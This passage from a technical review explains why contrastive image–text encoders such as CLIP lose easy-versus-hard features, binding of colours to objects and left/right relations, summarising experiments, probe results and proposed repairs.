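Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on images of a single object that had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They then compared each encoder's loss with the errors of linear probes for the three features. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better on colour but worse on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the photographed objects worse. The encoders differed in their settings, so these correlations do not prove that reducing the loss further would harm any one encoder.

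Colour is an easy feature in a measurable sense, because a probe can read it well even from an untrained network. Robinson and colleagues made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature or sampling negatives that resembled the anchor. With either change, a probe could read shape and texture more accurately but colour less accurately.

Their Proposition 2 explains the trade-off. It states that an optimal encoder suppresses any feature held constant across a batch. If every image in a batch is red, for example, colour cannot separate the partner from the negatives, so the encoder spreads the images over the whole sphere according to their other features. It does the same with a batch of blue images. Red and blue images then have the same distribution of embeddings, so an embedding carries no information about colour.

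The proposition requires a feature to be held constant, which ordinary batches never do perfectly. But an encoder that relies on colour is worst at telling apart images of the same colour, so concentrating the loss on difficult negatives brings training closer to that condition. The encoder then represents shape and texture better, but loses some of its information about colour.

### Attempts to keep every feature

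Robinson and colleagues' own remedy, *implicit feature modification*, makes matching harder without holding any feature constant. It leaves the images alone and shifts their embeddings in the direction that raises the loss most. For the negatives this is towards the anchor, and for the partner it is away from the anchor. Because the anchor has length 1, a shift of size $\varepsilon$ changes each similarity by exactly $\varepsilon$, and the modified loss is

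$$L_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true caption's score in the beach example drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and the sleeping-dog caption's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, which raises the loss from 0.134 to 0.721. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and the modified loss, so familiar features remain useful, but the partner has to outscore the other candidates by a wider margin before the training signal weakens.

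This improved all three probes on the images of coloured shapes at each of three temperatures. The gain on photographs was small, from 80.4 to 81.1 percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) retested implicit feature modification in *Learning the Unlearned*. The method raised accuracy on shape from 81 to 99 percent. But when they combined each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in an extra channel, the method lowered accuracy on the photograph from 29 to 11 percent, where guessing would give 10.

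Their own remedy applies Proposition 2 in several stages. They first train an encoder as usual and group the images by their embeddings, so that images in a group are similar in the features already learned. They then train another encoder whose negatives all come from the anchor's own group. The old features no longer separate the partner from the negatives, so the new encoder has to learn others. After the last stage, they concatenate the embeddings from all the encoders, which keeps any features the later encoders dropped.

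This raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 29 to 87 percent, and accuracy on the digits rose from 98 to 99. The comparison with implicit feature modification somewhat favors the method, because it trained for three stages of 200 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 200 epochs in total, and its final embedding was longer. In a longer run with only two groups per stage, the digits dominated until the fifth stage, when the encoder suddenly switched to the photographs.

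Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, fine-tuning part of its image encoder on about 12 million captioned images. They tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically despite visible differences. Average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 32.6 percent. Accuracy on colour and appearance doubled to 80 percent, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7 to 6.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP but did not report results for a model fine-tuned on the same images in the ordinary way, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

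Another approach is to obscure the easy feature some of the time. Tamkin and colleagues trained a second network to distort images in ways that made matching as hard as possible. Given photographs with digits pasted on them, it learned to scribble over the digits in many of the copies. Compared with standard distortions, this raised accuracy on the photographs from 58.8 to 69.3 percent and on the digits from 86.7 to 94.3 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the coloured shapes, accuracy on colour fell from 100 to 78 percent. The problem was still unsolved in October 2026, when Wu and colleagues proposed a new loss and tested it on blood-cell images, with 24 patients in the final evaluation.

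### Encoders trained on web data

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial images, and Chen and colleagues concede that their datasets are not fully realistic. Large encoders show similar patterns, though researchers have less control over the competing features.

Printed words in web images can act like the pasted digits, because many captions repeat them. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) detected text in 55 percent of the nearly two billion images in LAION-2B, a public training set. About 61 percent of those images with text had captions that repeated at least one of the words. Erasing the text lowered the average CLIP similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. When Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on data rich in such captions, the models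 became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on ordinary image–text tasks. LAION-2B's creators had filtered the data using CLIP's own score, which probably increased the proportion of images with text.

Large objects also crowd out smaller ones. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with one large and three small objects, then searched for the most similar picture of a single object. The match was the large object 65 percent of the time with OpenAI's CLIP and 78 percent with SigLIP. On real photographs the figures were 43 and 37 percent, higher than for any of the smaller objects. Contrastive training may not be the main cause, since they found the same bias in other vision transformers and traced it to the number of patches a large object covers.

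Their test used only the similarity score, so the embeddings could still contain information about the small objects that the score doesn't reflect. Results from linear probes suggest that they partly do. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that probes for objects' attributes in CLIP's image embeddings were about 90 percent accurate with two objects and about 60 percent accurate with many, which is still well above chance. In the two-digit experiment, by contrast, accuracy fell almost to the level of an untrained network.

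In long captions, the easy feature is often the opening sentence, which tends to summarise the rest. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences reduced its retrieval accuracy by 9.7 points, although the content was the same. Swapping the first two sentences reduced SigLIP 2's accuracy by 8.5 points. They then removed the summary from the training captions, sampled from the remaining sentences and added padding in front. Retrieval improved for both long and short captions and depended less on sentence order.

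The most direct test at a larger scale is Tonmoy (2026), *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, which studied an encoder trained on 888,800 audio clips. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13 to 89 percent, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 35 to 21 percent. Fine-tuning on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a sound such as laughter left emotion accuracy unchanged. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains and rain, which were enough on their own to tell the clips apart.

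Tonmoy then fine-tuned the encoder on 7,442 recordings of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones. With the words nearly constant, accuracy on emotion rose to 51 percent and accuracy on keywords fell to 85 percent, the kind of trade-off Proposition 2 predicts. These were single runs, and the emotion test also used actors reading matched sentences, which probably raised the emotion score.

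A better-controlled experiment kept the 29,428 clips but replaced their captions with 16 short descriptions of emotional tone. Emotion accuracy averaged 31 percent over three runs, compared with 22 percent with the original captions. Grouping clips with similar captions into the same batch had no such effect, because small differences between the captions still distinguished the clips. The new captions are close to class labels, so this training resembled ordinary classification. On a separate set of improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4 to 22.3 percent.

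## Which property belongs to which object

The caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" names two colours and two shapes, and its word order shows which colour goes with which shape. Representing that pairing is called *binding*. As in the example of the dog chasing the cat, ordinary batches give an encoder little reason to learn it. CLIP's embeddings still contain a good deal of binding information that its similarity score does not reflect, so it is important to distinguish what is missing from the embeddings from what is lost when they are compared.

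### CLIP as a bag of words

A *bag of words* records which words or things are present but not how they fit together. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP treats captions this way. For each photograph, the model had to choose between a correct caption and one with the properties or roles swapped. For a picture of a crouching cat beside an open door, for example, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right in 62 percent of 28,748 choices about properties. It averaged 56 percent on spatial relations and 61 percent on verb relations.

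Standard retrieval tests had not revealed this weakness. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two such tests, or cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models did only slightly worse. A model can therefore match images to captions well without using word order or layout. Contrastive training optimises the same matching task, so they argued that it does little to make a model learn either. As a remedy, they fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included reordered captions and similar-looking images as hard negatives. The resulting model, NegCLIP, has become a common baseline.

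### Binding that the score ignores

A wrong choice between two captions could come from the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison between them. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh examined these separately, using rendered scenes with two objects. They first repeated the caption test, in which CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one 56 percent of the time on CLEVR, a set of scenes with coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 51 and 50 percent on two sets of rendered animals.

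They then trained a linear probe for each shape to predict that shape's colour from a single embedding. On CLEVR, the probes were right 96 percent of the time from the image embedding and 100 percent from the text embedding, compared with about 12 percent for guessing among the eight colours. The test scenes contained only combinations of two coloured objects that the probes had not seen in training.

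Another of their tests was to detect whether a scene full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present does not help, since it is the same either way. A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings was right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. Comparing the image with two captions, one of which mentioned the red sphere, was no more accurate than guessing.

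### Three places to lose a property

Write $B$ for the binding in a scene, $X$ for the image, $P$ for the patch vectors and $Z$ for the embedding pooled from them. Since the encoder computes $P$ from $X$ alone, and $Z$ from $P$ alone,

$$I(B;X) \ge I(B;P) \ge I(B;Z)$$

No later step can restore what an earlier one discarded. The right repair therefore depends on where the loss occurs.

| Where the binding goes missing | What probes would find | Possible repair |
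|---|---|---|
| Before pooling | Patch vectors do not contain it | Retrain the encoder or give it sharper images |
| In pooling | Patch vectors contain it, the embedding does not | Pool differently or keep several vectors per image |
| In the comparison (present but unread) | The embedding contains it | Change the score |

The last repair takes much less computation than the other two, because a search company can keep its stored image embeddings. The other two require it to process every image again.

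*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how much information is lost in pooling in DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. Each test image contained 18 of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. Specifying which of the 64 were present took 39.9 bits. A probe recovered 92.2 percent of this information from the patch vectors, but the best probe recovered only 48.5 percent from the single vector that summarises the image.

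DINOv2 learns without captions and with a different loss from InfoNCE, so this result does not establish where CLIP loses binding. Huang and colleagues probed CLIP's summary vector joined to the average of its patch vectors. On a similar set of images, the probe recovered 47.7 percent of the binding information that the lists of colours and shapes did not already provide. For a version of CLIP that takes higher-resolution images, the figure was 56.4 percent. CLIP's pooled vectors therefore seem to lack much of the binding information in crowded scenes, but without a probe of the separate patch vectors we cannot tell how much pooling removed.

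### What a probe proves

As with the speech sounds, a linear probe missed much of the information, recovering only 14.3 percent of the binding from DINOv2's summary vector. A quadratic probe, which can multiply the vector's numbers together, recovered 44.9 percent, and the 48.5 percent came from a four-layer network. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) similarly reports that quadratic probes of DINOv2's patch vectors were much better than linear ones at telling whether two patches belonged to the same object. Even the best probe's result is only a lower limit on the binding information in a vector, since a stronger probe might recover more.

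A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered, but not that training put it there. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes to identify both objects in a scene, each by its combination of properties. The probes were right 96 percent of the time from CLIP's image embeddings and 100 percent from its text embeddings. With untrained encoders, they were still right 71 percent of the time for images and 60 percent for text, because a network with random weights can scramble its input without destroying the information in it.

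Koishigarina and colleagues ran a different control on CLEVR. They trained new encoders only to predict which colours a scene contained, a task that does not reward binding. Probes for the colour of each shape then scored 66 percent on the image embeddings and 85 percent on the text embeddings. A probe that could detect the two colours in a scene, but not which shape had which, would be right half the time when the colours differed and always when they were the same, which happens in about one scene in eight. That makes 56 percent overall, a fairer baseline than the 12 percent for blind guessing. Both scores are above it, so the control encoders had kept some binding anyway. CLIP's 96 and 100 percent are clearly higher still.

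Correlated properties can also raise a probe's score. In one of the two sets of animal scenes, the animal on the left was always blue or covered in grass, and the one on the right was always red or made of stone. A probe could predict an animal's colour from its position. Koishigarina and colleagues built the other set to remove this shortcut, and their probes still scored 95 percent on its images.

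### Changing the score

Two embeddings can both contain the binding even though their similarity does not depend on it. For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first holds which colours and shapes are present. The second holds the binding for images, and the third holds it for captions.

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (2, 1, 0) |
| "A red cube and a blue sphere" | (2, 0, 1) |
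| "A blue cube and a red sphere" | (2, 0, −1) |

A probe could read the binding perfectly from either the image or the captions. But the image has the same cosine similarity to both captions, 0.8, because cosine similarity never multiplies the second number of one embedding by the third number of the other. If we move the captions' third number into second place, the similarities become 1.0 for the correct caption and 0.6 for the swapped one.

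Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a correction for CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text embedding $v$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image embedding $u$, so the score became $u^\top A v$. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose from 58 to 95 percent on CLEVR's test scenes, and from 53 to 97 percent and 50 to 94 percent on the two sets of animals. Before the correction, the weights of the image and text probes on CLEVR had a cosine similarity of only 0.20, much as in the example. The correction raised it to 0.75.

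The gains on photographs were smaller. On Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, the matrix raised accuracy from 63 to 69 percent for properties and from 63 to 82 percent for relations, but only when the training batches included captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives as hard negatives. A matrix trained on ordinary batches scored 64 percent for properties and 59 percent for relations. On CLEVR, ordinary batches worked just as well, probably because there are only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so swapped captions often land in the same batch by chance. The correction also reduced a smaller CLIP model's accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs from 56 to 46 percent.

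The matrix also failed on pairings of colour and shape that never appeared in training. In an earlier version of the two-object test, which held out some pairings, such as a brown cube, the corrected model scored 1.29 percent on these, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP model scored 0.25 percent. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the data so that every pairing appeared in training, the matrix reached 94.3 percent.

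Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation for why linear probes work so well on two-object scenes. They found that CLIP's embedding of such a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. If each object may have a different vector for each position, these sums account for 84 percent of the variance in image embeddings and 92 percent in text embeddings. Replacing one object's vector with another's produces an embedding that probes classify as the edited scene.

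However, no simple rule combines "red" and "cube" into CLIP's vector for a red cube. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of the objects' properties, then tested them on scenes made up of new pairings. With enough training data, probes read the right individual properties from the predicted embeddings more than 80 percent of the time, but for image embeddings they identified the right objects at most 20 percent of the time. CLIP seems to have learned each pairing more or less separately, which would leave its two encoders with no shared rule for new pairings.

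Contrastive training can produce such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects, with swapped properties among the negatives. With 400 possible objects, the models needed about half of them in training to reliably match scenes made up entirely of new objects. With thousands of possible objects, 30 to 40 percent was enough. Neither the contrastive loss nor the single vector prevented binding here, but the task was easy because the "images" in the main experiments were lists of symbols that already separated the objects. A single embedding space may not be able to represent binding, spatial relations and negation at once, which a later section examines.

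### Images that differ in one detail

Many tests of binding pair two images with two captions and ask the model to match them. In most of them, the images show different scenes. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, calculate that 97 percent of the pixels typically differ, so a model may find the right match from the background or another object. To remove this confound, they generated 80 realistic scenes and edited each one about 22 times, changing a single detail such as a colour, a count or a position. On average, an edit changes 8 percent of the pixels. One of the two researchers checked every image and discarded 22 percent of the attempted edits.

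Each of the 1,776 cases gives four similarity scores, two for correct pairings of image and caption and two for incorrect ones. The model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7 percent, because four scores have six possible top pairs and only one consists of the two correct pairings.

All 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested scored below chance. The best, a large SigLIP 2 model, scored 13.9 percent, and the original CLIP scored 4.4 percent. The same SigLIP 2 model scored 49.5 percent on BiVLC, an older test with the same pass rule but different scenes. NegCLIP scored 7.0 percent, better than the CLIP model of the same size but still far below chance.

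A score below chance does not mean that a model prefers wrong answers, although Delisle and Perona interpret some of their results that way. The following scores are invented.

| Caption | Image with a red tin | Image with a blue tin |
|---|---|---|
| "A red metal tin" | 0.310 | 0.306 |
| "A blue metal tin" | 0.300 | 0.302 |

Each caption scores higher with its own image, so the model's scores do reflect the colour. The model still fails, because the red caption scores higher than the blue one on both images. This is likely to happen often when two images are nearly identical, and CLIP's embeddings of a scene and its edited version have an average cosine similarity of 0.986. If a model didn't use the edit at all, and each score were just a fixed value for the image plus a fixed value for the caption, the two correct scores would always add up to the same total as the two incorrect ones, so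 the model could never pass.

The most direct evidence about binding comes from comparing two kinds of edit. A bag-of-words encoder can pass a case where a red tin turns blue by noticing which colour is present, but this doesn't help when two objects exchange colours, because both images contain the same colours. The 22 models passed between 17.2 and 52.4 percent of the cases with a changed colour, but 21 of them passed at most 5.8 percent of those with exchanged colours. The exception, DreamLIP, passed 18.6 percent. It was trained on long, detailed captions written by a language model.

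Different scenes cannot be the only reason models do better on older tests. Every model also scored at or below chance on Winoground, which uses different scenes but gives both captions the same words in a different order. CompoSET measures only the similarity score, so it does not show whether the encoders lost a detail or kept it but the score does not reflect it.

### Adding a false detail

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, found that adding a false detail to a correct caption often raises its similarity to the image, when it should lower it. They used a language model to split captions of photographs into short phrases and to write a plausible but false variant of each phrase. They then compared CLIP's similarity score for one correct phrase with its score for the same phrase plus a false one. The main test had 509 such comparisons, which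 the researchers had checked by hand.

CLIP scored the correct, shorter caption higher than the longer one with a false detail only 34.0 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. It did so 40.2 percent of the time when the false detail described an object and 27.8 percent when it was a relation. A bag-of-words score would produce this difference, because a false relation often adds a second object that is in the picture. If elephants are standing near a log, "elephants away from the log" names two objects in the image, while "elephants" names one. CLIP may also score longer captions higher in general, since its training texts were rarely as short as a single phrase. The test does not separate the two explanations.

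Kargi and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on single phrases as well as whole captions, with the false variant of each phrase as a hard negative. Accuracy rose to 76.4 percent overall and to 79.2 percent for relations. Training on the phrases without their false variants gave only 30.6 percent for relations, so most of the gain came from the hard negatives. Accuracy on relations fell to 60.4 percent when a different language model wrote the training phrases.

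Both encoders had to change. Fine-tuning only the text encoder gave 50.6 percent on relations, and fine-tuning only the image encoder gave 47.1. The full method lowered average accuracy on ordinary image classification from 63.6 to 59.9 percent, though fine-tuning on the same photographs without phrases or hard negatives also lowered it, to 62.0.

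## Left, right, above and below

The caption "a dog to the left of a sofa" names two objects and places one relative to the other. CLIP and similar models usually match the objects and ignore the relation, so a search for this caption also returns dogs to the right of sofas. Researchers can reverse a spatial relation exactly by mirroring an image or replacing one word, then look for the difference in the patch vectors, the embedding and the score.

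### Testing position alone

A model can guess many spatial captions without using the picture. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) point out in *What's left can't be right* that a cow on grass, for example, is far more common than grass on a cow. Captions about left and right can't be guessed this way. On the left/right questions in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, CLIP answered 49 percent correctly, and five other models scored between 49 and 52 percent. Scale did not help either. Across four CLIP-type models whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 62.9 to 78.0 percent, left/right accuracy stayed between 50.0 and 50.5 percent.

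In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) also kept models from guessing other relations from the objects alone. Their What's Up benchmark consists of sets of photographs in which the objects stay the same and only the relation changes, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. All 18 vision–language models they tested did poorly. They also found little reliable data on spatial relations in LAION-2B. Neither giving more weight to training captions with prepositions nor fine-tuning on their new data solved the problem.

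### An image and its mirror

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied ten image–text encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. Their method uses the fact that mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right but keeps the same objects. Write $z(I)$ for the embedding of an image $I$ and $z(FI)$ for the embedding of its mirror image. The embedding is the sum of two parts:

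$$z^{+}(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) + z(FI)\big), \qquad z^{-}(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

The even part, $z^{+}$, is the same for a photograph and its mirror image, while the odd part, $z^{-}$, changes sign. If a probe applies a list of weights $w$ to both embeddings, its total for the photograph minus its total for the mirror image is

$$2\,w^{\top} z^{-}(I)$$

A linear probe can therefore distinguish a photograph from its mirror image only through the odd part. The same is true of the similarity score, which uses the caption's embedding in place of $w$. Suppose the photograph's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and its mirror image's is (0.8, −0.6). The even part is (0.8, 0) and the odd part is (0, 0.6). A caption with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.8 with both images, although a probe that uses the second coordinate can tell them apart.

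Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied this to 206 What's Up photographs, which show 103 pairs of objects, such as a pillow and a chair, in both left/right arrangements. A linear probe on the odd part identified the relation for object pairs it had not seen in training 77 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the encoder. A probe on the whole embedding was right 65 to 94 percent of the time.

The similarity score did no better than guessing. Given a caption and the two photographs of an object pair, it ranked the correct one higher 50.2 percent of the time, averaged over the ten encoders. A second test compared each photograph with its own mirror image. Some encoders score one of the two higher whatever the caption says, so this test also used the opposite caption and counted only the difference. This gave 47 to 51 percent.

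The direction is thus present but unused, though these photographs are a very simple case. The chair, armchair or table stays in the middle of the frame, and only the smaller object moves. A probe only needs to detect which side of the frame the smaller object is on, so its success does not show that the embedding records both objects' positions.

### Where the captions point

For an encoder to score left and right correctly, the difference between the two captions has to line up with the difference between the two kinds of photograph. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the average embedding of the "left" photographs minus that of the "right" ones, and $\delta$ the embedding of the "left" caption minus that of the "right" caption. The average advantage of the correct caption depends on the product

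$$\langle \Delta\mu, \delta\rangle = \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert \, \lVert\delta\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two differences. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that the angle was the problem. With ordinary wording, the cosine between the caption difference and the direction that separates the photographs was never larger than 0.08 in either direction, so the two were almost at right angles.

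Better wording rarely fixed this. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings scored between 48 and 56 percent on object pairs not used to choose it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then searched a million captions for each encoder, choosing the best caption pair on half of the object pairs and testing it on the rest. Nine encoders stayed near chance. The tenth, a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, reached a median of 67.8 percent over 20 repetitions, but one winning caption began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket", wording nobody would use in a search.

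A matrix applied to the text embeddings repaired much of colour binding, so a similar correction might work for spatial relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried rotating the captions' spatial directions onto those of the images, but no encoder reached their target of 70 percent. However, they estimated the image directions from artificial composites. Those directions did not carry over to photographs, so a matrix trained on photographs might do better.

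### Two objects that swap places

To study two moving objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut pairs of objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background. They made four images of each pair, with object A to the right of object B, below it, to its left and above it. The objects stayed upright, and the left and right images used the same two positions with the objects swapped. The 300 pairs gave 1,200 images.

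| Question | Source of the answer | Guessing | Ten encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, or one above the other? | Probe on the embedding | 50% | 99.8–100% |
| Which way round along that axis? | Probe on the embedding | 50% | 46–59% |
| Which of the four relations? | Probe on the embedding | 25% | 48–51% |
| Which of the four relations? | Similarity score | 25% | 25–31% |
| Which of the four relations? | Patch vectors and both objects' names | 25% | 81–99% |

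Identifying the axis and guessing the direction would answer half of the four-way questions correctly, almost exactly what the probe on the embedding achieved. Nonlinear probes did not help. Of 80 combinations of encoder, probe and input, only one exceeded 60 percent. It used an older CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, which had also passed 60 percent with a linear probe on a subset of the images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that pooling keeps the axis but loses the direction in the other nine encoders.

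That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The direction depends on which object is called A. Swapping the names turns "A left of B" into "A right of B", although the image and its axis are unchanged. The method that reads the patches is given both names, but the probes are given only the image's embedding. Unless something marks one object as A, no probe could give the direction for a new pair, even from a perfect record of the scene. A shift in the embedding common to all objects on the right would not help either, because when two objects swap places, one moves right and the other moves left.

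The same difficulty affects a test on 635 captions of cluttered everyday photographs, where probes on the embedding scored 48 to 54 percent and the patch method 72 to 75. A fairer test would train a separate probe for each kind of object, such as one for which side the dog is on. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* used that design for colours and found plenty of binding in the pooled embedding. For now, the composites show that the patch vectors record the direction and that the score does not reflect it. How much of the directional information survives pooling is still unknown.

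### Reading position from the patches

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou propose a repair that needs no training. Besides the ordinary embedding, the system stores an average of the patch vectors weighted by horizontal position, and another weighted by vertical position. If patch $j$ of $N$ has the vector $p_j$ and the horizontal position $x_j$, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the horizontal average is

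$$X_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j\, p_j$$

scaled to length 1. Its inner product with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" is negative if the patches that resemble a dog are mostly on the left and positive if they are mostly on the right. For the query "a dog to the left of a sofa", the system adds this term to the usual score:

$$\beta\,\big\langle X_I,\; t(\text{sofa}) - t(\text{dog})\big\rangle$$

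Here $t$ is the text embedding of an object's name, and $\beta$ is a weight that needs no labelled examples to set.

In an invented example, an image has three patches at positions −1, 0 and 1. Their similarities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to "dog", and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 to "sofa". Before scaling, the weighted average for "dog" is (−0.3 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or −0.033, and for "sofa" it is 0.033. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.067, which raises the image's score. In the mirrored image, the difference would be −0.067 and would lower the score. The word "left" only sets the sign, so no caption embedding has to point in the right direction.

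The patch vectors must first be comparable with text. Applying CLIP's final layers to each patch separately gave 13 percent on What's Up, far below chance. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead derived patch vectors from each encoder's pooling step, so that their weighted average is exactly the ordinary embedding. With these vectors, the same CLIP model scored 77 percent.

The main test used 118,287 photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects. For each query, it compared the correct photograph with photographs of the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. Depending on the encoder, the correct photograph ranked higher in 51 to 53 percent of left/right comparisons before the repair and 81 to 96 percent after it. For above and below, the ranges were 50 to 53 percent before and 78 to 93 percent after. When a correct photograph was ranked against 20 reversed ones, it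 came first in 37 to 75 percent of left/right queries, where guessing would give about 5 percent.

The repair has several costs:

- The stored index triples in size, or doubles with compression that costs about half a point of accuracy.
- The system has to process every image again to obtain its patch vectors, which took 21 to 99 minutes per encoder on one graphics processor. It cannot do this through an online service that returns only finished embeddings.
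- Something has to extract the two objects and the relation from each query. When a language model rephrased the queries freely, a simple parser found all three in only 37 percent of the left/right ones, and average accuracy fell from 87 to 63 percent.
- A weighted average gives each kind of object a single location, so it works less well when a photograph contains several of them.

The repair also made ordinary caption search slightly worse. In two standard tests, the share of searches that ranked the right image first fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points across all captions. The loss came entirely from the roughly 5% of captions where the parser found a relation, nearly always a vertical one. In a large collection, the position term can outweigh small differences in how well the images match the named objects. The term is therefore more useful for reordering images that already contain the right objects.

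On What's Up, an object detector that located both objects was 99 percent accurate, about the same as the best encoder with the patch method. But a search system would have to run the detector on every image for every query, or store all its boxes and labels.

### Training on relations

An alternative is to train on captions that state relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated photographs, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation from none to all. The models averaged 50.0 percent on What's Up, with no trend as the share rose. Even when every caption stated a relation, the embeddings of "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Models trained on captions with randomly chosen relations did equally well.

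An ordinary batch seldom contains the same objects in the reverse arrangement, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained three more models on batches that also included a mirrored copy of each photograph, captioned with the relation reversed. On every anchor, an encoder that ignores the relation then incurs the 0.69-nat loss calculated earlier. These models scored 47, 49 and 53 percent on What's Up. Three others, trained with the two versions always in different batches, scored 40 to 49 percent. Linear probes on the embeddings were right more than 70 percent of the time in both groups, so the models had learned something about position that their scores did not reflect.

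Each of these models saw the same 65,536 image–caption pairs more than 400 times, so they may have memorised the pairs without learning a general rule. One of three fine-tuning experiments on a pretrained CLIP model also suggests memorisation. The model reached a loss of 0.013 when trained on computer-generated scenes, but its score on What's Up fell from 50.5 to 48.5 percent.

Hoehing and colleagues had some success with a similar method. They pasted pairs of generated objects onto generated backgrounds, swapped the objects' positions to make a second version of each scene, and put both versions in the same batch. Each batch of 512 contained 32 such pairs, and the rest were ordinary captioned photographs. After fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy on real photographs rose from 49 percent to 57 percent for "left of" and 56 percent for "right of". Both rose, so a preference for one word cannot explain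 the gain. Some of the test captions are ambiguous, which limits how high any model could score.

The fine-tuning also reduced the cosine similarity between "left" and "right" captions from 0.989 to 0.595. But the similarity between two unrelated nouns fell from 0.790 to 0.173, so part of the drop came from the text embeddings spreading apart in general.

In a much simpler setting, contrastive training teaches left and right well. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used images made of a single row of ten pixels, with each object filling one pixel. Captions took the form "X is on the left of Y". The encoders learned the relation and applied it to pairs of objects that had appeared only singly in training. Adding more kinds of object improved this generalisation much more than adding more arrangements of the same objects.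 In a version with four-by-four-pixel images, accuracy on new pairs was 98 percent.

Yamamoto and colleagues also worked out how the image encoder does this. Some of its attention heads, which control the positions a transformer draws information from, gave more weight to the object further right, and others to the one further left. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, accuracy on new pairs fell to about half, although the model could still identify the two objects. The text encoder needed a second layer once the captions included both "X is on the left of Y" and "Y is on the right of X".

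The loss and the single embedding therefore do not rule out learning left and right. The testbed made the relation useful during training, because about one anchor in five would have shared a batch with its own reversal by chance. This follows from having 15 kinds of object in the paired scenes, ten images of each ordered pair and batches of 50. The testbed also tested the encoders on the same kind of image and wording as in training. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou set a harder test, since their models had to transfer what they learned to a different collection of photographs. Their models also trained on only 373,528 images, about a thousandth of what CLIP trained on. Their results show that these amounts of relational training were not enough, but larger and more varied training might still work.

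### The relation in the text embedding

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied what happens to the spatial relation on the text side. They built captions of up to five short sentences from annotated photographs, then changed one word or phrase, such as "on" to "beneath" or "red" to "blue". They trained a linear probe to identify the relation or colour from the original captions and measured how often it gave the new label for the edited ones. The table shows CLIP's results in percentage points above chance.

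| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end-of-text marker | 31.2 | 7.0 |
| Average of all the word vectors | 30.9 | 9.3 |
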